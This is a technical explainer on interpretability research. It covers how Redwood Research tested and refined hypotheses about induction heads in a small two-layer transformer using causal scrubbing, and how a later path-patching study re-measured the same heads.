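This example pairs the Dursley passage, which breaks off at "Mrs. Durs", with a news story about a football match in Barcelona. In the formulas below, $i$ is the position of the second "urs" and $j$ is the position of the first "ley", although the scrubs apply at every position. A prime marks anything the model computes on the football story. As before, $e$ is a token embedding, $o_h$ is the output of first-layer head $h$, and the formulas omit layer normalisation.

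**Values.** According to the hypothesis, the induction head copies only the plain token. Redwood therefore kept the embedding and took the whole first layer's output from the partner:

$$v_j = W_V\Big(e_j + \sum_h o'_h(j)\Big)$$

The queries and keys still come from the Dursley text, so the head attends to "ley" as strongly as it did before. It now copies a mixture of the embedding of "ley" and the first layer's output at the same position in the football story. This scrub recovered 90% of the loss, so the claim about values is nearly right, but the first layer contributes something to what the head copies.

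**Queries.** The claim here is that the head needs only the current token to determine what it looks for, so the query at the second "urs" becomes

$$q_i = W_Q\Big(e_i + \sum_h o'_h(i)\Big)$$

The scrub recovered only 51% of the heads' benefit when the first layer's contribution to the query came from the wrong text. Under the textbook hypothesis, this change should be harmless, because the embedding of "urs" is still in the query and the vector for "urs came before" is still in the key at "ley". In the original model, what the first layer adds at the current position must therefore considerably influence where the induction heads attend.

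The first layer might transform the embedding of "urs" in a regular way that the induction heads have learned to use, or it might supply information about the tokens before "urs". The 51% figure doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities, and Redwood needed the refined hypotheses to separate them.

**Keys.** The keys required a more elaborate scrub. Redwood could have kept the full output of head 0.0 and taken everything else from the partner. That would have tested whether the induction heads rely on this particular head, but not whether it works as a previous-token head. The textbook account requires both, so Redwood added two claims about what head 0.0 does:

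- its attention pattern does not need to adapt to the text;
- it matters only what the head copies from the position immediately before.

To test the claim about the pattern, Redwood took the attention weights of head 0.0 from the football story. To test the claim about position, it used the Dursley text only for what the head copies from the previous position, and the football story for all other positions. Let $A'$ be the attention weights from the football story and $P$ the product of the head's output and value matrices. The scrubbed output of head 0.0 at "ley" is then

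$$\tilde{o}_{0.0}(j) = A'_{j,\,j-1}\, P e_{j-1} + \sum_{l \neq j-1} A'_{j,\,l}\, P e'_l$$

The first term carries the information that "urs" came before. The second carries only information about the football story. The key at "ley" combines this output with an embedding and seven other head outputs, all from the football story:

$$k_j = W_K\Big(\tilde{o}_{0.0}(j) + e'_j + \sum_{h \neq 0.0} o'_h(j)\Big)$$

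The size of the first term depends on the token at that position in the partner text. If it is an ordinary word at which head 0.0 puts 90% of its attention on the previous token, the information about "urs" reaches the key at nearly full strength. But if the football story has " Barcelona" there, head 0.0 attends largely to the start marker and might put only 40% of its attention on the previous token. The information then arrives at less than half strength, and the induction head may attend to something else. Deviations from the simple pattern in the partner text can therefore hurt performance even when head 0.0 would have followed the pattern perfectly on the Dursley text.

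Despite all these replacements, the key scrub recovered 79%. Most of the information the keys need does seem to come from the previous token through head 0.0. The Anthropic team had emphasised this part of the account most, and it held up far better than the seemingly uncontroversial claim about queries.

### All three scrubs together

Each of the three tests so far left two of the induction heads' inputs intact. The textbook hypothesis is that all three claims hold at once, so Redwood also made all the replacements in one run. The scrubbed model recovered 35%.

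| Experiment | Values | Queries | Keys | Loss recovered | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | intact | intact | intact | 100% | 0.160 |
| Value scrub | embeddings only | intact | intact | 90% | 0.165 |
| Key scrub | intact | intact | previous token through head 0.0 only | 79% | 0.171 |
| Query scrub | intact | embeddings only | intact | 51% | 0.186 |
| All three scrubs | embeddings only | embeddings only | previous token through head 0.0 only | 35% | 0.194 |
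| Baseline | other text | other text | other text | 0% | 0.213 |

The losses between the original and the baseline can be calculated from the percentages. In the combined run, the loss was about 0.019 lower than the baseline, which leaves 0.034 of the heads' benefit unexplained.

The combined test is drastic, as the 81-term formula for the attention score shows. The query scrub preserves the nine terms with an embedding on the query side, and the key scrub preserves, at least roughly, the nine terms with head 0.0 on the key side. Only the K-composition term that compares "urs" with "urs came before" is in both groups.

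The other 80 terms remain, because resampling replaces information rather than deleting it. In 64 of them, both sides now come from the football story. These terms favour the same positions as they would if the model were reading that story, so they can draw the head's attention away from "ley". The remaining 16 compare pieces of one text with pieces of the other. Many of the 80 terms may be tiny, but the matching term has to outweigh their combined interference, and a recovery of 35% suggests that it often doesn't.

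The combined figure is about what you would expect if each scrub independently removed a fixed fraction of the benefit, since 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79 is 0.36. This may be a coincidence, because nothing in the method implies that the percentages should multiply. Still, it gives no reason to think that combining the scrubs causes any extra loss. Scrubbing based on the claim about queries causes most of the loss, followed by scrubbing based on the claim about keys.

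Redwood concluded that the simple hypothesis was quite wrong for these heads, but its researchers were not very surprised by the numbers. They had described the experiment to some of the people who wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper and asked them to guess how much of the loss it would recover. Their guesses were roughly in the right range, so they evidently did not expect the minimal circuit to account for everything that trained induction heads do.

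The minimal circuit is still the usual explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the two kinds of head, previous-token heads and induction heads, as "sufficient to implement the induction behaviour" in the two-layer model. That can be true in the sense that one head of each kind is enough to build a mechanism that does induction. But heads 1.5 and 1.6 lose about two thirds of their benefit when they keep only the inputs that this mechanism needs and their other inputs come from another text.

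## Five refinements and what each one recovered

Redwood used the 35% as a starting point. The researchers looked at attention patterns and activations inside the scrubbed model, guessed which useful information they had removed, and wrote a new hypothesis that restored it. They did this five times, always with the same model, the same selected tokens and the same 0.053 gap in loss to explain. The first three hypotheses let the induction heads use progressively more of the original text. The fourth reduced that access, and the fifth restored a little of it.

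### The same token by several routes

The first guess came from the attention patterns of the first layer, where many heads attend substantially to the current position. A head that does this at "urs" reads the embedding of "urs" and adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also noted later that, to the extent a first-layer head attends to its own position, its output is a linear transformation of the normalised token there, so the induction heads may have adapted to reading it alongside the plain embedding.

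Let $\bar a_h$ be the share of attention that first-layer head $h$ gives to the current position on average, and $P_h$ the product of its output and value matrices. Leaving out layer normalisation, the residual stream then contains roughly this much about the current token:

$$\Big(I + \sum_h \bar a_h P_h\Big)\, e_i$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the plain embedding. Training fits the induction heads' matrices to the whole sum, so they need not work well on $e_i$ alone. The original query scrub gave them the plain embedding of "urs" together with transformed copies of an unrelated word from the football story, so part of the query represented the wrong word.

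The new hypothesis is that the induction heads use all eight first-layer heads, but only through the attention those heads typically give to one fixed position. For queries and values this is the current position, and for keys it is the previous one. To test this, Redwood took every first-layer attention pattern from the partner text and used the original text only for what the heads copy from the permitted position. With $A'^{h}$ for the attention weights of head $h$ on the football story, the query at the second "urs" becomes

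$$q_i = W_Q\Big(e_i + \sum_h \Big[A'^{h}_{ii}\, P_h e_i + \sum_{l \neq i} A'^{h}_{il}\, P_h e'_l\Big]\Big)$$

The weights come from the football story, so they don't reflect how the first layer adapts its attention to the Dursley text. The induction heads can benefit only from attention patterns that hold across texts, such as a head putting about 40% of its attention on the current token.

Recovery rose to 76% for queries, 86% for keys and 97% for values, and to 62% with all three scrubs at once. With value recovery nearly complete, Redwood left that part of the hypothesis unchanged in all later rounds.

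The refined hypothesis keeps the textbook induction rule but adds routes by which the tokens it compares and copies can reach the head. For example, first-layer heads other than head 0.0 evidently also carry some of the previous-token information used in the keys. The added routes account for 27 of the 65 points that the textbook hypothesis did not recover, and those 27 points are not evidence against the basic rule.

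### Two matching tokens in a row

The account of queries and keys was still incomplete, and Redwood had two ideas about why. First, as Elhage and colleagues had already suspected, the heads might match longer patterns, responding more strongly to XAB...XA than to AB...A alone. In the Dursley text, " D" would be the X. Second, the heads might take the candidate B itself into account and attend only to tokens worth copying. A head could learn to skip commas, for instance.

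Under the previous hypothesis, the query contained only "urs" and the key at "ley" contained only the token before it. The second refinement lets both use the last three tokens. The key at the first "ley" can use "ley", "urs" and " D", and the query at the second "urs" can use "urs", " D" and the full stop after "Mrs". The plain embeddings at both positions also come from the Dursley text, but the first layer's attention patterns still come from the football story.

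You can write down exactly how much room this gives the induction heads. The first-layer attention weights no longer depend on the Dursley text, so on average each query and each key is a fixed linear function of three tokens. If you ignore layer normalisation and positional vectors, the part of the attention score that comes from the Dursley text on both sides is

$$\sum_{a=0}^{2}\sum_{b=0}^{2} e_{i-a}^\top M_{ab}\, e_{j-b}$$

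Each matrix $M_{ab}$ combines all the routes by which the token $a$ places before the current position can interact with the token $b$ places before the candidate. The textbook rule uses only the term with $a=0$ and $b=1$, which compares "urs" with "urs". A two-token match adds the term with $a=1$ and $b=2$, which compares " D" with " D". The three terms with $b=0$ involve the candidate itself, so they could work as a gate.

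The larger window raised queries to 87%, keys to 91% and the joint result to 76%. Redwood also tried other sets of positions. The last three tokens, for both queries and keys, were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

This shows that the heads use the neighbouring tokens, but not what they use them for, since the window allows all nine comparisons at once. Better evidence for the two-token match comes from experiments by Adam Scherlis of Redwood, described in a replication note that Olsson and colleagues published. Scherlis replaced the attention scores of induction heads in two-layer attention-only models with simple rules. A rule that attended only to the first token and to exact AB...A matches recovered about 65% of the loss difference. Extending the rule to ABC...AB patterns recovered another 10%. These percentages can't be compared directly with those from causal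 scrubbing, because Scherlis replaced the attention scores themselves and not the information that goes into them. But his rule specifies exactly what counts as a match, unlike Redwood's three-token window.

The preference for longer matches also appears in Mistral-7B, a much larger, ordinary language model with 1,024 heads. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured the model's attention on passages from four novels and divided the attention each earlier token received by the head's average attention at that distance. Tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.71 times the average, and those that followed a two-token match received 3.80 times. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to a one-token match, 101 responded at least one and a half times as strongly to longer ones. In one head in the middle of the model, the ratio rose from about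 21 to 176 as the match got longer.

These are measurements of attention in unaltered runs, so they don't show which inputs cause it. Passages with longer matches may also tend to resemble each other in other ways, and a head could be responding to that resemblance. Still, you would expect this pattern if induction heads in general, and not just those in Redwood's small model, match on several tokens.

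Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens reach the induction heads through head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens at once. Values carry no positional information in this model, so such a head outputs a weighted mix of those tokens, and their order affects the mix only through the weights.

### Heads that attend to copies of a token

The third refinement deals with a problem in the test itself. Three first-layer heads often attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, wherever they appear in the text. Heads 0.2 and 0.5 do this most clearly, and head 0.1 to some extent. This holds for most of the tokens Redwood selected for the experiment.

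Redwood's example is a political text in which " Democratic" occurs several times. At the last occurrence, head 0.2 attends to all of them. Suppose there are three, at positions 20, 60 and 100, with attention weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A first-layer head copies only from token embeddings, and these are identical at all three positions, so the head's output at position 100 is

$$0.3\,P e_{\text{Dem}} + 0.4\,P e_{\text{Dem}} + 0.3\,P e_{\text{Dem}} = P e_{\text{Dem}}$$

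This is exactly what the head would write if it gave all its attention to position 100. The spread of attention makes no difference.

It makes a large difference once the attention pattern comes from another text. Say that position 100 in the football story is " Barcelona", which also occurs at positions 35 and 80, and that head 0.2 gives 0.3 of its attention to position 100 and 0.7 to the other two. The scrub keeps these weights. It takes the token at position 100 from the political text, but positions 35 and 80 lie outside the permitted window, so their tokens come from the football story. The scrubbed output is then

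$$0.3\,P e_{\text{Dem}} + 0.7\,P e_{\text{Barc}}$$

In each of the original runs, the head wrote a clean copy of a single word. The scrubbed output is mostly the wrong word.

Averaging over many texts hides a head's attention to copies of the current token, because the copies can be almost anywhere. Head 0.2 may give all of its attention to tokens identical to the current one in every text, but its average pattern at this position shows a peak of perhaps 0.3 at the current token, a little attention to the start marker and a thin spread over everything else. The first two refinements assumed that only a head's typical attention to fixed positions matters, which discards most of what these heads contribute.

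Head 0.0, the previous-token head, has a similar but smaller problem because it sometimes departs from its usual pattern. Redwood therefore ran heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on the original text when computing queries and keys, without restricting where they attend or what they copy. The other four first-layer heads kept the three-token restriction. Queries now recovered 98% and keys 97%. Values stayed at 97%, and the joint result rose to 91%.

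Most of the earlier shortfall in queries was therefore due to information that passes through these four heads. The values had recovered 97% even with resampled attention patterns, so the first layer affects where the induction heads attend much more than what they copy.

### Giving up five points for a stronger claim

Redwood was happy with the 91% score but not with the hypothesis, because it left half of the first-layer heads unscrubbed, so almost any information from the earlier text could reach the queries and keys. Head 0.2, for example, attends to copies, but from " GOP" it also attends to " Democratic" and " Party". Redwood suspected that this has to do with "soft" induction, where seeing AB makes a model expect something like B after tokens that resemble A, though the head probably has other uses. When the head runs unscrubbed, all of this goes into the queries and keys, and a good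 score doesn't show which part the induction heads need.

The fourth refinement replaces this freedom with a definite claim. If heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 mostly attend to copies of the current token, then the induction heads should need nothing from them except what they would write if they attended only to the current position. Redwood tested this by treating that output as the estimate and taking only the error from the partner text:

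$$\tilde o_h(i) = P_h e_i + \big[\,o'_h(i) - P_h e'_i\,\big]$$

The problem disappears in the " Democratic" example. On the football story, head 0.2 attends only to copies of " Barcelona", so the error between its actual output and the estimate is zero, and the scrubbed output is a clean copy of " Democratic". If the partner text had " GOP" at this position, the error would not be zero, and the query would contain some noise.

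Redwood made this change only for the queries. It treated keys and values as in the second refinement and no longer treated the previous-token head specially. Queries recovered 97%, one percentage point less than when the four heads ran freely. Keys fell back to 91%, values stayed at 97%, and the joint result was 86%.

The result for queries is the clearest success of the series. The textbook hypothesis recovered 51% of the benefit with queries built from the plain embedding alone. The induction heads need several transformed versions of the current token, plus some information about the two tokens before it. They gain almost nothing from the rest of what heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 do.

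Redwood preferred the fourth refinement, at 86%, to the third, at 91%, because it is more specific. It allows every swap that the third does and many more, including all those that involve distant text in the four heads. It could have failed in more ways, so its score is more informative than that of the third, which leaves half of the first layer alone.

The more specific hypothesis scored 86% rather than 91%, a small difference in absolute terms, since five percent of 0.053 is less than 0.003 in average loss. But there is no agreed rate at which to trade loss for specificity. In its appendix on the method, Redwood Research prefers more specific explanations when all else is equal, which is rarely the case. The 91% hypothesis may be more useful for identifying which parts of the model induction needs, while the 86% hypothesis is more informative about what those parts contribute. The percentage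 alone can't settle which hypothesis is better, and a researcher who reports only the highest score has an incentive to make the hypothesis as unspecific as possible.

### The previous-token head's exceptions

With queries at 97%, most of the remaining shortfall was in the keys. Redwood traced it to places where head 0.0 does not attend to the previous token. One example is a blog post containing "I've been". The curly apostrophe is two tokens because of its encoding, and at "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". It does something similar at "been", to a lesser extent.

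The researchers found several such exceptions and wrote a simple rule to identify them. A position is atypical if

- the previous token is part of a curly quotation mark or apostrophe;
- the previous token is " a" or " an", in which case the head tends to attend two tokens back;
- the current token is a full stop or " to", where the head attends more to the current token than usual.

All other positions are typical. The fifth refinement is that the attention pattern of head 0.0 at each position depends only on whether that position is typical or atypical. Redwood tested this by replacing the head's pattern at each position with its pattern at the same position in another text, where that position had the same type.

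This is the only hypothesis about the induction heads whose interpretation includes a yes-or-no feature of the text, so it is the only one that uses causal scrubbing's search for inputs with the same feature value.

Redwood applied the rule only to the keys, which raised the loss recovered from 91% to 94% for the keys and from 86% to 89% for the joint test. (The write-up gives the gain for the keys as 94% to 97% in one sentence, but its lists of results show 91% and 94%.) Redwood considered the hypothesis clearly somewhat wrong, since it lumps together exceptions that have little in common. For example, the pattern from a position after " a", where the head looks two tokens back, can replace the pattern at a full stop, where the head looks at the full stop itself. Redwood thought the hypothesis would be easy to improve, but kept it for simplicity.

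Scherlis's replication note suggests that induction depends little on these exceptions. When Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token everywhere, the model kept 99% of the loss difference for that head. The damage in Redwood's test probably comes from exceptions in the partner text, as when head 0.0 attends to the start marker at " Barcelona". The fifth refinement prevents many such cases by matching typical positions with typical ones. If so, part of the missing 14% was noise from the overly strong claim that the head's attention pattern could come from any text, rather than a gap in the explanation of induction. This is an inference, because Scherlis may have used a different model and different texts.

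The fifth refinement is also why two different figures are cited. Redwood Research's main post on causal scrubbing describes the hypothesis after the fourth refinement and reports 86%. The separate post on induction heads describes the fifth refinement in an appendix but gives its 89% figure in the introduction. Neither summary leads with the 91% from the looser hypothesis.

### All rounds side by side

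The last column of this table is not from Redwood. It is the product of the separate figures for queries, keys and values.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook: embeddings for queries and values, head 0.0 for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1. All first-layer heads, through typical attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
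| 2. Last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| 3. Heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 run freely for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 reduced to the current token for queries; keys as in 2 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with typical and atypical positions for head 0.0 in the keys | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The last three rows show the trade-off between specificity and loss. Of these three hypotheses, the fourth allows the most swaps and scores 86%, the fifth allows somewhat fewer and scores 89%, and the third allows the fewest and scores 91%.

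The product of the three separate scrubbing results was close to the joint result for the textbook hypothesis, and it stayed within two percentage points in every later round. This makes it more plausible that errors in the three inputs reduce performance roughly independently. If queries and keys could compensate for each other, each scrub would do little harm alone, and the joint result would be much worse than the product. If the scrubs mostly damaged the same predictions, the joint result would be better than the product, because scrubbing another input does little further harm to a prediction that no longer benefits from induction.

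The way the head computes its output also gives a rough reason to expect multiplication. The attention score is a product of query and key, and the head multiplies the value by the resulting attention weight. If a scrub weakens the useful part of one of these by a fifth, the output should weaken in proportion. But softmax and log loss are both nonlinear, so this does not explain why the numbers agree so closely.

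Six matches are also weaker evidence than they look. The textbook scrubs lose 49, 21 and 10 points separately. If the losses added, the combination would be left with 20%, but the actual figure was 35%, so multiplication is clearly better there. For the first refinement, addition predicts 59% and multiplication 63%, and the result was 62%. In the remaining rounds, the separate losses are so small that the two predictions differ by less than two points, too little to distinguish them. The rounds also share the same model, texts and partners, and five of them have the same figure for values. All the figures are averages, so they could hide strong interactions on particular tokens that cancel out overall.

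### What kind of explanation this became

Like the textbook hypothesis, the refined ones are mostly claims about which paths matter, and Chan and colleagues describe them that way in their draft. Redwood warns in its post on the experiment that the hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable to humans.

The final hypotheses place fairly strong limits on where information flows. Under the fourth refinement, the induction heads' queries and keys each depend on three of the 300 tokens in a text, the values depend on one, and the first layer does not need to adapt its attention to the text. If the queries relied heavily on the topic of the passage, or on how often "urs" had occurred so far, scrubbing would have removed that information and the score would have dropped. A hidden mechanism is therefore unlikely to make a large difference to the average loss, at least on the selected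 tokens.

The refinements also suggest that the textbook account is more wrong about how tokens reach the induction heads than about which tokens matter. Recovery rose by 54 points between the textbook hypothesis and the fifth refinement. The first refinement added 27 of these points, and the fourth added 10 compared with the second. Both gains came from giving the induction heads better versions of tokens that the textbook account already used. Only the 14 points from the second refinement required tokens that the textbook leaves out. The last 3 came from the exceptions. The exact split could have been different if Redwood had made the changes in another order.

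Redwood used causal scrubbing both to develop these hypotheses and to evaluate them. The researchers had few choices to make, such as the width of the window and which three heads to treat separately, so they are unlikely to have overfitted the hypotheses to the data. But they stopped when the score was satisfactory, and another set of restrictions might have scored as well.

The hypotheses specify much less about what the induction heads do with their three tokens. Suppose a text contains both "Dursley" and "Bursar", and the tokeniser splits "Bursar" into " B", "urs" and "ar". When " D" and "urs" come up again, a head that matches two tokens should attend to "ley", while a head that matches only one would attend to both "ley" and "ar". The three-token window is compatible with either behaviour. To predict which one the model shows, you would have to work out what the nine matrices in the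 attention score compute, and Redwood's hypotheses leave those matrices as they are.

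## A second test of the same model by path patching

Redwood's 2022 percentages are based on the average loss over selected tokens. An average can stay almost the same while many individual predictions get better or worse, and the selection favours places where induction helps. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, tested the same two heads on every token in 100,000 texts and measured the change in each prediction separately. Their version of the textbook hypothesis explained 28.2% of the heads' effect, which rose to 73.5% after three refinements.

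### Two texts and a list of paths

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced what one attention head sent to particular later components and left its other connections unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths from input to output.

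In path patching, a hypothesis is a list of important paths. The experimenter feeds a reference text $x_r$ into the important paths and a counterfactual text $x_c$ into all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be the same as when the model runs on $x_r$ alone.

Take a network with two layers that each add their output to their input:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

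The input appears four times, once for each path. Suppose you think the second layer makes no use of what the first layer adds. Then the only unimportant path is the one through both layers, and the experiment computes

$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = f_1\big(f_0(x_c) + x_r\big) + f_0(x_r) + x_r$$

Path patching is a simpler relative of causal scrubbing. The hypothesis doesn't specify what a component computes, so the experimenter doesn't have to find texts that agree on some feature, and two texts are enough for each run. Almost all of Redwood's 2022 tests on the induction heads already worked this way, because each text was paired with only one other and the claims were mostly about paths. The larger change in 2023 was in the measurement.

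### Counting changes in both directions

The score starts from the average unexplained effect, or AUE. In the induction experiment, it is the average absolute change in loss on a prediction:

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\ell_H - \ell\,\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the original model's loss on the token that actually came next in the reference text, and $\ell_H$ is the loss on the same token after the replacements that $H$ permits. The average runs over pairs of texts and over all the tokens in them. As in 2022, the baseline is the hypothesis that nothing passing through heads 1.5 and 1.6 matters. It has an AUE of 0.702. The proportion explained is

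$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{AUE}(\text{baseline})}\right) \times 100\%$$

The paper's general definition uses a wider baseline, the effect of replacing the entire input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that if a model is usually right and very confident, replacing its whole input raises the loss so much that even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%. Replacing only the paths through the two heads avoids this problem.

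In the same notation, the 2022 score used the change in the average loss:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_H - \mathbb{E}\,\ell\,\big|$$

The two measures differ only in whether you take the absolute value before or after averaging, but this can change the result considerably. Suppose a dataset has two predictions. Replacing the heads' output raises the loss on the first by 1.0 and lowers it on the second by 0.6. Under some hypothesis about the heads, the loss rises by 0.4 on the first and falls by 0.3 on the second. The average loss then goes up by 0.2 for the baseline and by 0.05 for the hypothesis, so the loss recovered is 75%. The average absolute change is 0.8 for the baseline and 0.35 for the hypothesis, so the proportion explained is 56%.

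There is a case for each measure. Redwood chose the average loss in 2022 because it didn't want to have to explain noise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give another reason for averaging, using the question "Which animal is bigger?" as an example. A model's answer depends on the facts about animals it stores, but also on how common each animal's name is. If the dataset also contains the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger", the effects of name frequency cancel out in the average, and the test picks out the parts of the model that store the facts.

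*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) showed that errors in a hypothesis can cancel out in the same way. A commenter on the post suggested averaging the absolute changes, as the path patching paper does. This measure is stricter, but it is still an average, so a hypothesis can fail badly on a few rare texts and still score well. Where rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the largest unexplained effect.

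### From 28.2% to 55.2%

The paper's example is a line from a pop song, "I missed you so bad I missed you so". The model predicts "much" after the first "so" and correctly predicts "bad" after the second. The second "so" is at position $i$ and "bad" is at position $j$.

The first hypothesis makes the standard claims about values and queries, but its claim about keys is looser than Redwood's in 2022. Redwood had let head 0.0 use only the previous token, with an attention pattern from another text. In the new test, the head could use the current token and all earlier tokens.

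| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | Queries and keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook paths | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | – | 28.2% |
| All first-layer heads, at the current or previous position | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 52.5% | 48.6% |
| Three-token window for queries and keys | – | – | – | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Candidate token added to the keys of head 1.5 | – | – | – | – | 73.5% |

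A dash marks a figure that the paper does not give. It also reports the first result for keys as 53.5% in one place.

The first refinement adds the same routes as in 2022. The current token can reach the queries and values through all eight first-layer heads, and the previous token can reach the keys through the same eight heads.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this with spliced texts. To compute the query at the second "so", they put "so" at the end of the counterfactual text and ran the first layer on the result. In 2022, Redwood had instead reused attention patterns from the partner text, which caused problems with heads that attend to copies of the current token. Splicing should largely avoid this. If " Democratic" is the only token from the reference text, there are no other copies of it, so head 0.2 can attend to the right position. This may be why the 2023 paper needed no special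 treatment for these heads.

Values and queries improved by more than 20 points, but keys hardly improved. The refinement had given the keys seven more heads but had also limited head 0.0 to reading the previous token. The researchers concluded that the tokens before that one were useful after all.

The second refinement therefore widened the window, letting the query use the last three tokens up to $i$ and the key use the three tokens before $j$. In the song, both windows contain "missed you so", so a head that matches several tokens in a row can detect the match. Three was the shortest window that performed well, as in 2022. Oskin found a compatible pattern in Mistral-7B, where tokens after a three-token match drew even more attention than those after a two-token match.

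However, the window added only 6.6 points. The hypothesis now contained every path that should matter for induction, but it still left almost half of the heads' effect unexplained.

### Newport Folk, Newport Jazz

To find what was missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens. They held one reference text fixed, drew many counterfactual texts, and calculated the average change in loss for each token:

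$$\mathbb{E}_{x_c}\big[\,\ell_H - \ell\,\big]$$

This time they kept the sign, which shows whether the patched model did worse or better than the original. They call the method path patching attribution. They applied it to head 1.5, keeping the paths in the three-token hypothesis and replacing the head's other inputs.

One of the texts, a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste, mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk", as an induction head should. The patched model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". This would count in the hypothesis's favour under the 2022 score, but it counts as an unexplained change under the 2023 score.

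The patched model did worse on tokens like "Bat" (the start of "Batiste") and "Newport" when they had appeared earlier in the article. Induction can't account for all such repeats. For example, the article introduces its subject as "Jon Batiste" and later switches to "Mr. Batiste". The first "Mr." has no earlier "Mr." to match, so a pure induction head wouldn't predict "Bat" there, even though a name that has come up once in an article is quite likely to come up again.

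The researchers proposed that head 1.5 uses this regularity too, and called it parroting. The head raises the probability of a token merely because the token has already appeared, whatever came before it. For this, the head only has to attend to earlier tokens in proportion to how likely they were to repeat in the training data, and then copy them. Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$. Roughly, the attention score would then be

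$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx m(t_i,\, t_{j-1}) + r(t_j)$$

The first term, $m$, is high when the current token matches the one before the candidate, which is induction. The second, $r$, is high when the candidate is the kind of token that tends to repeat, which is parroting. Softmax exponentiates the sum, so each earlier token gets attention in proportion to $e^{m} \times e^{r}$. A name, which tends to repeat, can therefore get some attention without a match and much more with one.

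Attention patterns support the proposal. In another text, head 1.5 kept attending to "Brazil" and "UFC" from many positions. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads (2024)* describes simpler attention-only transformers that learned to predict artificial sequences from the statistics of each sequence. They first used how often each token had appeared, then which token followed each token, and finally which token followed each pair of tokens. Head 1.5 seems to combine parroting, which resembles the first strategy, with ordinary induction, which resembles the second, and matching on two tokens, which resembles the third.

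Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the three-token hypothesis on two subsets of the data. The induction subset uses Redwood's 2022 list of tokens. The repeats subset contains tokens that had already occurred in the text, except the 200 most common. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Data | Baseline effect | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
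|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.432 | 0.244 | 44% |
| Induction subset | 0.907 | 0.219 | 76% |
| Repeats subset | 1.444 | 0.777 | 46% |

The baseline for all tokens is 0.432 here, but it was 0.702 at the start of the experiment. The paper does not plainly explain the difference. Most likely, these figures are for head 1.5 alone, since the surrounding analysis is about that head. The unexplained effects fit this reading. If the three-token hypothesis explains 55.2% of 0.702, it leaves 0.314 unexplained. Replacing the inputs of only one of the two heads should leave a smaller number, such as 0.244.

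The hypothesis works much better on the induction subset than on the repeats subset, as the parroting account predicts. But it does no better on all tokens than on repeats, so the percentages don't show that the problem is specific to repeated tokens. The average unexplained change, however, is more than three times as large on repeated tokens as on all tokens.

The last refinement provides better evidence. Parroting requires head 1.5 to have information about the token it would copy, and the three-token hypothesis had excluded this candidate from the keys. Adding paths from the candidate to the keys of head 1.5 raised the proportion explained from 55.2% to 73.5%. This shows that the candidate affects where the head attends, though not necessarily through parroting. The same paths would let an induction head skip a comma after a match because commas are rarely worth copying, which is the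 gating that Redwood had considered in 2022. In the formula above, the term $r(t_j)$ covers both parroting and this gating.

It also casts some doubt on the interpretation of one earlier result. Redwood's three-token window in 2022 covered the candidate and the two tokens before it, whereas the 2023 window covered only the three tokens before the candidate. Some of the 14 points the 2022 window added may therefore come from parroting or gating rather than longer matches.

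### Why 28.2% and 35% don't measure the same thing

The two studies differ in three ways that affect the percentage, so 28.2% is not a repeat of the 35% measurement.

The 35% comes from tokens that Redwood selected because induction helps there, and the 28.2% comes from all tokens. The choice of tokens matters a lot, since in the 2023 results the same hypothesis explains 76% on the selected tokens and 44% on all of them.

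The 2023 score also counted both increases and decreases in a token's loss against the hypothesis, whereas in the 2022 score, lower losses on some tokens could offset higher losses on others.

Finally, the 2023 claim about keys was looser, which should have raised the score. It allowed head 0.0 to use any earlier token and its own attention pattern, so the test made fewer damaging replacements. Yet the keys recovered 79% in 2022 and explained only about 53% in 2023. The choice of tokens, the new measure or both must have lowered the figure by more than the looser claim raised it.

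Such sensitivity is common. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two removed components in exactly the same way. When they varied how components were removed in well-known circuits, the scores often changed significantly. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

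The two studies' results are more similar in order than in size. In both studies, values came out best and queries worst. The largest single improvement in both came from giving the heads transformed copies of the tokens, and a three-token window was enough each time.

In 2022, the separate scores for values, queries and keys multiplied to almost exactly the joint score. Here the joint score is higher than the product. For the textbook paths it is 28.2%, compared with a product of 17%, and after the first refinement it is 48.6%, compared with 35%.

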